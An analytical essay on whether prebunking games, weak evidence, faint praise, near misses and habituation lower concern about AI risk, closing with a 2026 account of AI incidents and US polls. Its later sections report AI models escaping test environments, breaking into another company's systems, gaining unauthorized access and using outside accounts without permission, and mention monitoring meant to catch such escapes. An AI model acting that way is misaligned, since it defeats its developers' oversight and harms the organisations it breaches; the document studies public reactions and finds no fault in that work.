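Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five papers on two similar online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and teaches players to recognize fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Players had rated true and false news on seven-point scales before and after the game. Most of the papers also included people who played Tetris or no game.

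Researchers can use ratings on a scale to estimate how often a person would rate a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. This proportion is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always rates true items above false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used this measure because it makes fewer assumptions than d′, and they measured suspicion separately.

The table gives their pooled results as effect sizes in Cohen's *d*, the measure from the previous section.

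| Change from before to after | Prebunking game | Tetris or no game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true from false | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Suspicion of all items | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Players became clearly more suspicious than the comparison groups, but the small difference in judgement could easily have been due to chance.

In the largest experiment, 13,564 people played *Bad News*, and the chance of rating a true item above a false one rose from 0.88 to 0.91. This seemed to show an improvement, but both true items were so well known that a game was unlikely to make anyone doubt them. One was that Donald Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border, and the other was that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players rated them 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game. The false items were inventions that people could not be so sure about,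 such as a salary dispute delaying the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*.

Another experiment used more obscure true items, such as a report that television ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low. This time players of *Bad News* believed both true and false items less, and did not get significantly better at telling them apart. A new warning about AI is probably more like the item about television ratings. Few readers can check it from memory, so a general rise in suspicion could easily make them doubt it.

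Greater suspicion alone can make belief fall much more for false items than for true ones, a pattern that the researchers who developed *Bad News* had taken as evidence that the game worked. Suppose people call 60% of false items and 5% of true items false before a game, and 74% and 11% afterwards. Rejection rises by 14 percentage points for false items and only 6 for true ones, yet d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, is about 1.9 both times. People are so sure of most true items at first that a modest rise in suspicion leads them to reject only a few more.

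### Replications and replies

Independent evidence supported the criticism of *Bad News*. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications by teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada. The 353 participants rated 24 false and 8 true tweets, played *Bad News* or Tetris, then rated the tweets again. Among those who played *Bad News*, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and by 0.51 for true ones. The analysis favoured the hypothesis that the game had no effect on judgement by about eight to one.

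People may have believed the true tweets as much as before, even though they rated them lower. Graham and colleagues note that the game could have changed how players used the rating scale, so that a 4 after the game meant what a 5 had meant before. Participants also had some reason to be suspicious, because three-quarters of the tweets were false.

Seabrooke and colleagues re-examined a study in India in which 1,002 people appeared to get better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing *Bad News* (*d* = 0.45). Everyone in that study had seen the same headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues recruited 150 Indians and showed half of them the sets in reverse order. Neither judgement nor suspicion changed significantly overall, and suspicion rose only among people who saw the headlines in the original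 order. But the sample was too small to reliably detect a slight improvement in judgement.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why the game might not improve judgement. It focuses on spotting false news and gives players little practice in recognizing true news. Some of the warning signs it teaches also appear in reliable reporting. Earlier research found plenty of one such sign, polarizing language, in reputable newspapers. People may also judge news partly by intuition, which explicit rules do little to improve.

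The inoculation researchers have responded by changing the game and analysing more data. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, added exercises with feedback. These improved judgement, mainly because players got better at recognizing real news. In one of their experiments, with 2,558 people, those who played *Bad News* without the exercises became more suspicious (*d* = 0.35) and no better at telling true from false. Suspicion rose less among those who also did the exercises (*d* = 0.16), but their judgement improved only slightly (*d* = 0.06).

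Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reply in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. Van der Linden is again a co-author. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) takes the same position, as its title indicates.

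Stafford found the meta-analysis fairly persuasive but noticed that all the data came from the inoculation researchers' own group. If their experiments share a flaw, running more of them won't remove it. He imagines a case where all the false items had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, so people could learn to spot them without getting better at judging ordinary news. The famous true items in the largest *Bad News* experiment are a real example of how the choice of items can make a lesson look more precise than it is.

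An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), covered 42 studies with 42,530 participants and also found that inoculation improves judgement. But only 12 of the studies reported how well people distinguished credible information from misinformation. Seabrooke and colleagues add that, in the studies included in both this meta-analysis and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's analysis, inoculation mostly made real news seem less credible.

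Each side may be right about different prebunking lessons. There is good evidence that *Bad News* makes people more suspicious, some of it from outside the group that made the game. But the critics have mostly studied games, whereas Simchon's team also included videos. The critics' results also don't rule out a small improvement in judgement. A study of responses to AI warnings would need to measure changes in both suspicion and judgement for the message it tests.

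### Other warnings about misinformation

Methods other than inoculation can also lower belief in true information. In a 2020 experiment, a general warning about misleading information on social media made people believe both true and false headlines less. Another team found something similar in a larger experiment, published in 2024, with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

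Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts fact-checked a claim, gave tips for judging the news, or reported on the spread of misinformation. The researchers wrote two versions of each kind, one meant to cause less doubt. A control group saw none of them. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four also lowered belief in the true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, only the fact-checks lowered belief in the false statements, while four versions lowered belief in the true ones. None of the versions had a significant effect in Hong Kong. The new versions generally did no better than the old ones. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had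 disappeared.

Stafford cites this experiment as independent evidence that inoculation increases suspicion, but it did not test inoculation. It suggests that people can become more doubtful without learning any counterarguments. If newspapers often report that stories about AI are exaggerated, their readers might for a while be less likely to believe a true story about an AI system that escaped from its developers.

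### Accurate warnings that frighten people

None of the experiments described here used warnings about AI, so the idea that a lesson on fearmongering would lead people to reject accurate ones is an inference from research on other subjects.

The best support for it comes from *Go Viral!*, because the game teaches fearmongering as one of its three techniques. In a randomized experiment, people who had just played it rated true news posts about COVID-19 as more manipulative than people who had played Tetris did. But the game also covers fake experts and conspiracy theories, and the ratings are averages for all the true posts, so the lesson on fearmongering may not have caused the difference. A week later, players no longer differed from the others in how they rated true news.

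Whether such a lesson improves judgement depends on how much more often false warnings use frightening language than accurate ones do. Suppose 60% of false warnings about AI are frightening, but only 10% of accurate ones are. Someone who rejects every frightening warning and believes all the others would then have

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53

If half of the accurate warnings are frightening too, the same rule gives

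d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.50) = 0.25 − 0 = 0.25

This is much worse than the 1.05 that people managed without any lesson in the first example, so they would have done better to keep using their own judgement. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe probably resemble the second case, because even a careful argument has to mention that very many people could die.

A researcher could test this with frightening and reassuring statements, some true and some false. The table shows the results to expect if a lesson improves judgement and if it only makes people distrust frightening statements.

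| Statement | Accurate? | If judgement improves | If people distrust fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked into a company. | Yes | Belief stays the same or rises | Belief falls |
| An AI system has seized control of the American power grid. | No | Belief falls | Belief falls |
| Developers retrain models that misbehave. | Yes | Belief stays the same or rises | Belief stays the same |
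| No AI model has ever left its test environment. | No | Belief falls | Belief stays the same |

Both kinds of lesson would look equally successful in an experiment that used only the story about the power grid. The last statement also matters, because people who have learned to distrust fear have no reason to question a false reassurance. If a company misleads them, they might keep believing, wrongly, that AI is under control.

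*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a similar comparison, with true and false statements for and against climate action. One of the inoculations made people slightly better at recognizing false statements that favoured delay (an effect of 0.11), but not at judging the other statements. People still accepted true statements in favour of climate action about as readily as before. The analysis was exploratory, and the inoculation did not teach people to distrust fear. Still, the result suggests that people can learn to resist misinformation about a serious danger without becoming much more doubtful about accurate warnings.

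If prebunking makes people doubt everything they read about AI, they may dismiss both a researcher's warning and the company's reassuring reply. Those who believe that AI is under control would then tend to keep believing it, and those who believe that it is dangerous would be harder to reassure. A lesson only about appeals to fear would make people doubt warnings more than reassurances, because warnings are usually more frightening.

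Signal detection theory requires researchers to know which items are true, so it is harder to apply to arguments about catastrophic risk than to reports of incidents. Researchers can check whether a model left its test environment, but they have no comparable way to check whether a future system could kill everyone. If people found that argument less convincing after a lesson on fearmongering, the result would show that they had become more resistant to it, but not whether their judgement had improved.

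## How weak evidence and near misses can lower concern without inoculation

A minor AI incident can leave people less worried even if nobody refutes an argument or warns them about manipulation. They may conclude from the small scale of the incident that AI can't do much harm, or credit engineers with preventing a disaster that was avoided by luck. They may also get used to such news. In a poll these reactions could look like inoculation, but they imply different responses to a later argument about catastrophic risk.

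### Small incidents as evidence

Someone who reads about a contained incident might think that if this is the worst AI can do, there is little to fear. That inference can be sound, depending on how likely such an incident would be if AI were gravely dangerous compared with if it were not.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, includes exactly this comparison. Let D mean that AI poses a grave danger, S that it does not, and E that a small, contained incident occurs. In terms of odds, the rule is

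P(D | E) / P(S | E) = [P(D) / P(S)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | S)]

The left side is the odds that AI is dangerous after the incident. The first ratio on the right is the odds before it, and the second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the incident is if AI is dangerous than if it is safe.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.20 probability that AI poses a grave danger. The odds of danger are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. If the reader thinks a small incident is half as likely if AI poses a grave danger as if it doesn't, learning of one lowers the odds to 0.125, a probability of 0.125 / 1.125 ≈ 0.11. If the reader thinks an incident is twice as likely if the danger is real, learning of one raises the odds to 0.50, a probability of 0.50 / 1.50 ≈ 0.33.

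So the same event can reassure one person and alarm another, even when both reason correctly from their assumptions. The table shows assumptions that would lead to each reaction.

| | Reassured reader: if AI is dangerous | Reassured reader: if AI is safe | Alarmed reader: if AI is dangerous | Alarmed reader: if AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident this year | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
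| Chance that it is small and contained | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a small, contained incident | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The two readers disagree most about what a dangerous AI would do at first, and they can't settle this by looking at the incident. The reassured reader expects such an AI to cause serious harm as soon as anything goes wrong, while the alarmed reader expects its early failures to be small. Gwern Branwen, for example, predicts that they will look amateurish.

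More incidents of the same kind would widen the gap between the two readers' estimates. If each reader treats three incidents as separate pieces of evidence, the reassured reader's probability of danger falls to about 0.03 and the alarmed reader's rises to about 0.67. Treating them as separate is risky, though, because if the reassured reader is wrong about how a dangerous AI would first fail, they will misread every incident in the same way.

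This kind of reassurance is easy to confuse with inoculation. Suppose a researcher later presents an argument for catastrophic risk that triples the estimated odds of danger for readers who have no answer to it. An inoculated reader has a partial answer, so the argument multiplies that reader's estimate by only 1.5.

| Reader | Probability of danger before the argument | After the argument | Rise |
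|---|---|---|---|
| Heard of no incident | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Took the incident as evidence of safety | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Inoculated | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The last two readers finish with the same belief for different reasons. The reader who took the incident as evidence of safety started out less worried, but the argument still tripled the odds, as it would for someone who had heard of no incident. This reader's belief rose by only 16 percentage points, compared with 23 for the person who had heard of no incident. A researcher who compared only these point changes could mistake the difference for mild inoculation. Comparing the odds before and after the argument would avoid the mistake.

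### A weak reason can displace better ones

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, found that weak evidence for a prediction can make people think it less likely to come true, though under Bayes' rule supporting evidence should make it seem more likely. They called this the weak evidence effect.

One question in a study described by Brown University (2011) asked how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. People who first read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buyers gave lower answers than people who read nothing about it. Yet other participants, who judged the tax credit by itself, considered it a reason to expect more such cars.

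*The ''Weak Evidence Effect''* (Scharfenberg, 2011) reports another experiment, run about a month before the American midterm elections of 2010. All 98 participants read that elections for the House of Representatives were coming up, and some also read that a Republican candidate in a close Colorado race had won a newspaper's endorsement. Those who read about the endorsement thought a Republican takeover less likely than the others did.

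The effect also appeared when people had money at stake. In two of the five experiments, participants chose between a guaranteed $10 and a gamble that paid $30 only if the predicted event occurred. The gamble pays more on average if the event's probability is above one third. In one example, participants could bet that milk in a refrigerator would spoil by a certain date. People who learned that the power had been off for 30 minutes were less willing to bet on this than people who knew of no power cut.

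Fernbach and his colleagues think that people concentrate on the cause someone has given them and neglect the others. A person told about the $250 tax credit considers whether it would persuade anyone to buy a car and decides that it would not, without considering rising petrol prices or better batteries, which they might otherwise have thought of.

The same could happen if a journalist asks people how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and mentions a chatbot that threatened a user. They may consider only whether a chatbot like that could cause a catastrophe. People who hear no example might think of weapons or much more capable systems. Sloman suggested that a speaker could undermine an opposing position by emphasizing its weakest argument. A commentator who wanted people to believe that AI is under control could therefore keep bringing up the chatbot.

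Unlike the reassured reader's inference, this reaction is a mistake, because the chatbot's threat leaves the other reasons for worry intact. It may also be short-lived. Fernbach told Good Morning America that participants in all five experiments had to decide quickly, by intuition, though he thought weak evidence probably affected slower decisions too. A later catastrophic-risk argument would give people the causes they had neglected. If only neglect had lowered their concern, the argument should persuade them about as well as it persuades anyone else.

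### Inferring what a speaker has left out

People may also lose confidence in a claim when its supporter offers little evidence for it. If a mathematics teacher recommends a student for a mathematics degree and mentions only good manners, the reader will suspect that the student is bad at mathematics. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain this effect of faint praise as an inference from missing evidence. Good manners count slightly in the student's favour, but the teacher's silence about mathematics counts against the student much more.

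Let *h* be the claim that the student is good at mathematics, and *n* the absence of any comment on it. The omission lowers belief in *h* if

P(*n* | *h*) < P(*n* | not *h*)

This holds only if the reader thinks the teacher knows how good the student is and would want to mention real talent. A tutor who hardly knows the student might not mention talent even if the student had it, so the reader can learn little from the tutor's silence.

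The same three researchers had already tested this in *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009). They asked 95 students at Cardiff University to rate from 0 to 100 whether a university should accept an applicant called James to study mathematics. The students then read a reference and rated him again. When his mathematics teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, his average rating fell from about 58. When the teacher first praised his mathematical ability, the average rose to 77.5, and the remark about punctuality then raised it further.

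The same weak remark had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met James once a term. The difference between the teacher's effect and the tutor's is less certain, because it was significant only in a one-sided test. Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely the referee was to mention mathematical talent if James had it. Predictions based on these answers correlated moderately with the students' final ratings (*r* = 0.43).

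*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested whether weak evidence backfires only when people expect a speaker to show the strongest evidence available. In the experiment, a participant judged whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants could see all the sticks, and each could show the judge one. The judge knew that one contestant would be rewarded for a verdict of "longer" and the other for "shorter".

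Suppose the contestant who wants the verdict to be "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. On its own, the stick supports that verdict, but if it is the longest of the five, the other four are 6 inches or less and the average is probably below 5 inches.

Before judging, the 723 participants said which stick from an example set they would expect a contestant to show. About two-thirds expected the strongest one. After seeing weak evidence, such as the 6-inch stick, they rated the contestant's side 34.7 on average, on a 100-point scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence backfired. The others averaged 50.1, so the evidence hardly moved them. Barnett and colleagues did not assign these expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game.

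Neglect of other causes could not easily explain this pattern, because everyone saw the same kind of evidence. But Barnett and colleagues accept that such neglect may contribute to the effect in other settings. Their own account fitted the judgements best, though only slightly better than a simpler one in which people treat any evidence below a certain strength as evidence against the claim.

With AI, the inference would depend on who picks the incident. Suppose a campaigner who has warned of catastrophe for years is asked for the best evidence and describes a chatbot that insulted a customer. Listeners will reasonably suspect that the campaigner has nothing worse to report, and may become more confident that AI is under control. The campaigner could avoid this by giving a stronger reason first, as James's teacher did.

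A company that reports its own minor incident has the opposite motive. It wants the public to hear about its mildest failures, so a mild one is little evidence that it has had no worse ones. Listeners who consider the company's motives should be less reassured than if a critic had reported the same incident, just as a 6-inch stick means something different when it comes from the contestant who wants "shorter".

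Scott Alexander's worry about the Christian and the Mithras argument resembles faint praise, but he feared that a bad argument would make people ignore the next one too. With faint praise, people infer that the campaigner has no better evidence, so they now think the danger is less likely. They have no reason to ignore another researcher who does have better evidence, and they might be surprised enough to take it seriously.

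### Escapes that look like successes

Research on near misses is more relevant to AI incidents because it concerns events. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin have studied what people learn from near misses, which are events that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *Close encounters*, Dillon gives the examples of a mudslide that trees happen to divert from a house and a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city.

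Dillon distinguishes two ways people can see the same near miss. They can take it as a disaster that the system avoided (a resilient near miss), which makes them feel safer, or as a disaster that almost happened (a vulnerable near miss).

Organizations often treat lucky escapes as successes. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, had students and NASA staff rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, although only luck separated the near miss from a failure. The 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* may be a real example. A reader commenting on Bruce Schneier's blog post *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) recalled that rubber seals had burned partly through on earlier flights,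 and that people in effect called those missions safe because the seals had held.

*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found a similar tendency in decisions about personal safety. People who knew of an earlier near miss were less inclined to buy flood insurance or evacuate before a hurricane. According to Newswise, the pattern held for professional risk experts as well as the general public. If so, a run of harmless incidents may also reassure people who work on AI safety.

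The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) covers household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. In all three settings, people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur. When they could see it as a disaster that almost happened, that interpretation counteracted the effect and encouraged precautions.

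In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants facing a hurricane threat about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences. Others heard about a near miss with conspicuous bad consequences. A third group heard about no near miss, which helps show how much each kind changes behaviour. The group that heard about the harmless near miss was less likely to take protective measures than either of the others.

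Drawing attention to the harm that nearly happened removes the false comfort people take from a near miss, but it may not make them more careful than if they had never heard of the event. Campaigners who hope an AI incident will act as a warning shot might stress how close it came to disaster and only undo the reassurance given by its harmless outcome.

The three researchers consider the reassurance a mistake, but it can be reasonable when people don't know how often escapes turn into disasters. A few harmless escapes should not change the estimate of someone who knows the rate is one in ten, but they are evidence for someone who doesn't know the rate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the rate is one in ten or one in two. Three harmless escapes have a probability of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 in the first case and 0.5³ ≈ 0.13 in the second, so after seeing them the person should give the lower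 rate a probability of about 0.85.

Nobody knows how often AI incidents lead to disaster, so it is hard to say how much the harmless ones should reassure people. Past near misses also involved earlier systems, and a record of few disasters with today's models is weaker evidence about a model that can plan its own escape.

Even detailed statistics may not remove the ambiguity. Researchers at Georgetown University report that aircraft came close to colliding in 5 of 16,433 encounters near the Memphis airport and 21 of 253,360 near Atlanta's, so the rate at Memphis was almost four times as high. They ask whether a high rate means that a collision is more likely or that the people in charge are good at handling aircraft close together.

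Dillon thinks near misses mainly change how dangerous a hazard seems, not how likely it seems. Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more optimistic in general after a harmless escape, which helped explain why they took fewer precautions. People's general willingness to take risks did not change. A person might therefore give the same probability of an AI catastrophe before and after an incident, yet feel less need for regulation. Researchers who measured only the probability would miss this change.

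In the earlier example of the AI agent that copied itself to a rented server, the company could report that its monitoring caught the copy within the hour. A critic could report that a technician happened to be working late and that nobody else was due to check until Monday. Both accounts could be true. The company's account would probably leave readers feeling safer, though it contains no rebuttal to any argument about more capable agents.

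Its readers might then respond weakly to a later warning, even without any counterarguments. Dillon notes that people with different near-miss experiences react differently to the same facts about probability and cost, and that such facts may not be enough to make people act. The story told with the facts also matters. If the agent's capture had reassured people, a researcher who gave them only an estimated probability of catastrophe might get little response. Explaining how easily the technician could have missed the copy might work better.

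Some evidence from real storms doesn't fit the laboratory results. In a 1998 study that Dillon recounts, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter examined two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran followed, that unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on people's decisions about whether to leave. A single false alarm or minor failure may likewise count for little in how people who follow AI, most of whom have seen many, judge a new threat.

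### Getting used to incidents

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly. The first report of a model deceiving its operators may shock people, while the tenth may get little news coverage. People can habituate even if they never conclude that AI is safe.

*Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* offers related evidence from a field study and two laboratory experiments. After a near miss, people's concern about that kind of attack fell over time. They also came to think the attempt had been less close to succeeding, which partly explained the fall. Their concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly. These studies show how concern fades with time, but they don't show how people respond to a series of incidents.

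If worry about AI fades in the same way, people might soon stop thinking about escaped agents but keep a vaguer unease about AI. They would still have no prepared answer to a catastrophic-risk argument. An unfamiliar kind of incident could also quickly restore their attention. That would be less likely if they had stopped worrying because they believed they could refute the critics.

### What each explanation predicts

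A study could compare people who read only about a minor incident with people who also read a refutation of the worries it raised. If concern falls just as much without the refutation, inoculation is not needed to explain the fall. If only the group that read the refutation resists a later argument about catastrophic risk, that would be hard to explain by weak evidence or a near miss alone. These effects can also occur together, since a company can refute its critics and describe a lucky escape as a success in the same statement.

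The table gives the main predictions for someone who believes that AI is under control. The predictions about later arguments are mostly inferences, because the experiments on weak evidence and near misses did not test whether people resist a strong attack.

| Explanation | Is a refutation needed? | What changes? | Is the effect specific to an argument? | What would reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
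| Inoculation | Yes | The response to later arguments, even if present worry stays the same | Partly: strongest for refuted arguments, with some spread to new ones | Forgetting the refutation or learning that it was wrong |
| Bayesian inference from a small incident | No | Present belief in danger; later arguments keep their force | No | A serious incident, or good reason to think dangerous AI would fail in small ways first |
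| Weak evidence effect | No | Present belief in danger, at least in quick judgements | No, but it depends on attention to one weak reason | Thinking of other ways AI could cause a catastrophe |
| Faint praise | No | Present belief in danger | It depends on one speaker's case | Stronger evidence, or learning that the speaker did not know of any |
| Near-miss effect | No | How dangerous AI feels and how much precaution people want | No, but it depends on the kind of hazard | Learning how close the incident came to disaster |
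| Habituation | No | Present worry and attention | No, but it depends on the kind of incident | An unfamiliar or much more serious incident |

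## Public opinion after the AI incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 roughly followed the sequence that the immunization hypothesis describes. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI and some outside experts offered reassurance, and in September the heads of several AI companies gave much graver warnings. If the incident and the reassurance had made people resistant to such warnings, the September ones should have changed opinion less than they otherwise would have.

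Nobody knows how much public opinion of AI would have changed without the July incident, because nearly everyone had the chance to hear about it, which left no comparison group. Polls can still show whether concern about AI collapsed, who became more worried and roughly when.

### The July incident and later disclosures

On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Readers could therefore see the incident in either of the ways Dillon distinguishes, as a disaster avoided or as one that almost happened.

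Although the incident did little harm, it may have frightened people too much to work as a weakened attack on the belief that AI is under control.

The public heard about other incidents too. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had gained unauthorized access, which the company learned after the model emailed a researcher. The day before its July disclosure, OpenAI said it had shut down another internal model that had escaped its test environment. A week after the disclosure, it reported a few more cases in which its models had used accounts on outside services without permission. In late August, it published a full report and acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed early signs of trouble in May.

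An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company and that staff always try to fix the flaws. The employee said that nobody could fix every flaw a creative AI might exploit, and did not sound reassured, although people who see many escapes might get used to them.

### Alarm and reassurance

Some of the first people to raise the alarm already expected a catastrophe. Nate Soares told the Associated Press that people should take the incident as "a warning shot to not make them smarter", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, asked what to expect from "future, much more powerful models" if developers could not contain this one. Both comments appeared within three days of the disclosure, so many people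 heard a stronger argument soon after learning of the incident, with little time to hear a rebuttal first.

Other experts reassured people by offering counterarguments. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that people have launched cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that let models attack also help people build defences. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar argument on the first day. People who accept this argument have an answer to the worry that AI will help hackers, but not to the worry that AI will stop obeying its developers, which was the more unusual part of the incident.

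Thickstun also gave people a reason to discount the alarm. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he said investors take the company's stories about dangerous models as a sign that its models are powerful. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so nobody should have been very surprised.

OpenAI's messages mixed alarm with reassurance from the start. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" but described the models as pursuing a narrow testing goal. A week later, it added that the more advanced of the models involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

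OpenAI's August report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), offers both a stronger warning and more reassurance. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It also says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and that it has made such monitoring compulsory for tests of its most capable models. This addresses the fear that the same thing will happen again. However, OpenAI does not explain why a much more capable model would remain under control, and it warns that future incidents may look different.

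McGuire wrote that a defence should be threatening rather than reassuring, and OpenAI's August report fits that description best of all these messages. But a reader who accepted everything in it would conclude only that AI is under control as long as safeguards keep up. A researcher could later argue that safeguards will fall behind without contradicting anything in the report.

The September warnings were the closest thing to a strong attack. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worthwhile. Elon Musk echoed the call, and the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries and companies to act, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts*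 (2026). Some warnings were about extinction. Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%.

President Trump responded on September 14, mostly with unsupported reassurance. In ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Trump calls the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and says the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, he told a technology conference by phone that "the robots will not be taking over". None of these statements explains why a more capable model would stay under control. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also called the risks overblown.

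Trump also accused the people giving the warnings of a conspiracy and compared their claims to the investigation of his links with Russia. His adviser David Sacks had already spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the election season.

This resembles the brief warning about politically motivated groups in van der Linden's climate experiment, which prevented almost a third of the petition's effect:

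R ≈ (6.5 − 0.5) / (20 − 0.5) ≈ 0.31

So a listener who trusts Trump might become somewhat more resistant to warnings about AI without learning a single counterargument.

### What the polls found

Polls from 2026 consistently show that Americans are more negative than positive about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of randomly selected participants and finds this result in all of them, though their questions differ. People give milder answers when a question offers a middle option, which 37% chose in the Pew Research Center's survey.

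The table gives the main American results. The first row and the Pew survey come from before OpenAI's disclosure on July 21.

| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23 | 1,397 | Effect of AI on day-to-day life | 55% more harm than good, 34% more good |
| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488 | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited |
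| Reuters/Ipsos | August | – | Effect of AI on society | 36% negative |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20 | 1,277 (±3 points) | Effect of AI on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 (±2.9 points) | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | September | – | Effect of AI on day-to-day life | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good |
| Quinnipiac | September | – | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned, 25% not |
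| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | October 9–13 | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

Other September polls found similar worry about the largest risks. About two-thirds of Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

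The two Reuters/Ipsos polls are the most useful for the immunization hypothesis, because they come from either side of the September warnings. Reuters (2026), in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, reports the rise from 36% to 39% and calls the second figure the highest since the question began in March. But each poll has its own sampling error. If the August poll had the same margin as the September one, the margin for the change between them is

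√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

A rise of 3 points is within that margin, so opinion may not have changed at all.

Even an exact figure for the rise would not show whether the July incident had made people resist the September warnings. If the warnings would have raised the share by 10 points in a country that had never heard of the incident, a rise of only 3 points would suggest strong resistance. If they would have raised it by just 1 point in such a country, the same 3 points would suggest that the incident had made people easier to persuade. In the notation used earlier for the five premises, the polls allow at most a rough estimate of *d*₁, the effect of the argument on people who have heard of the incident, and no estimate of *d*₀, its effect on people who have not.

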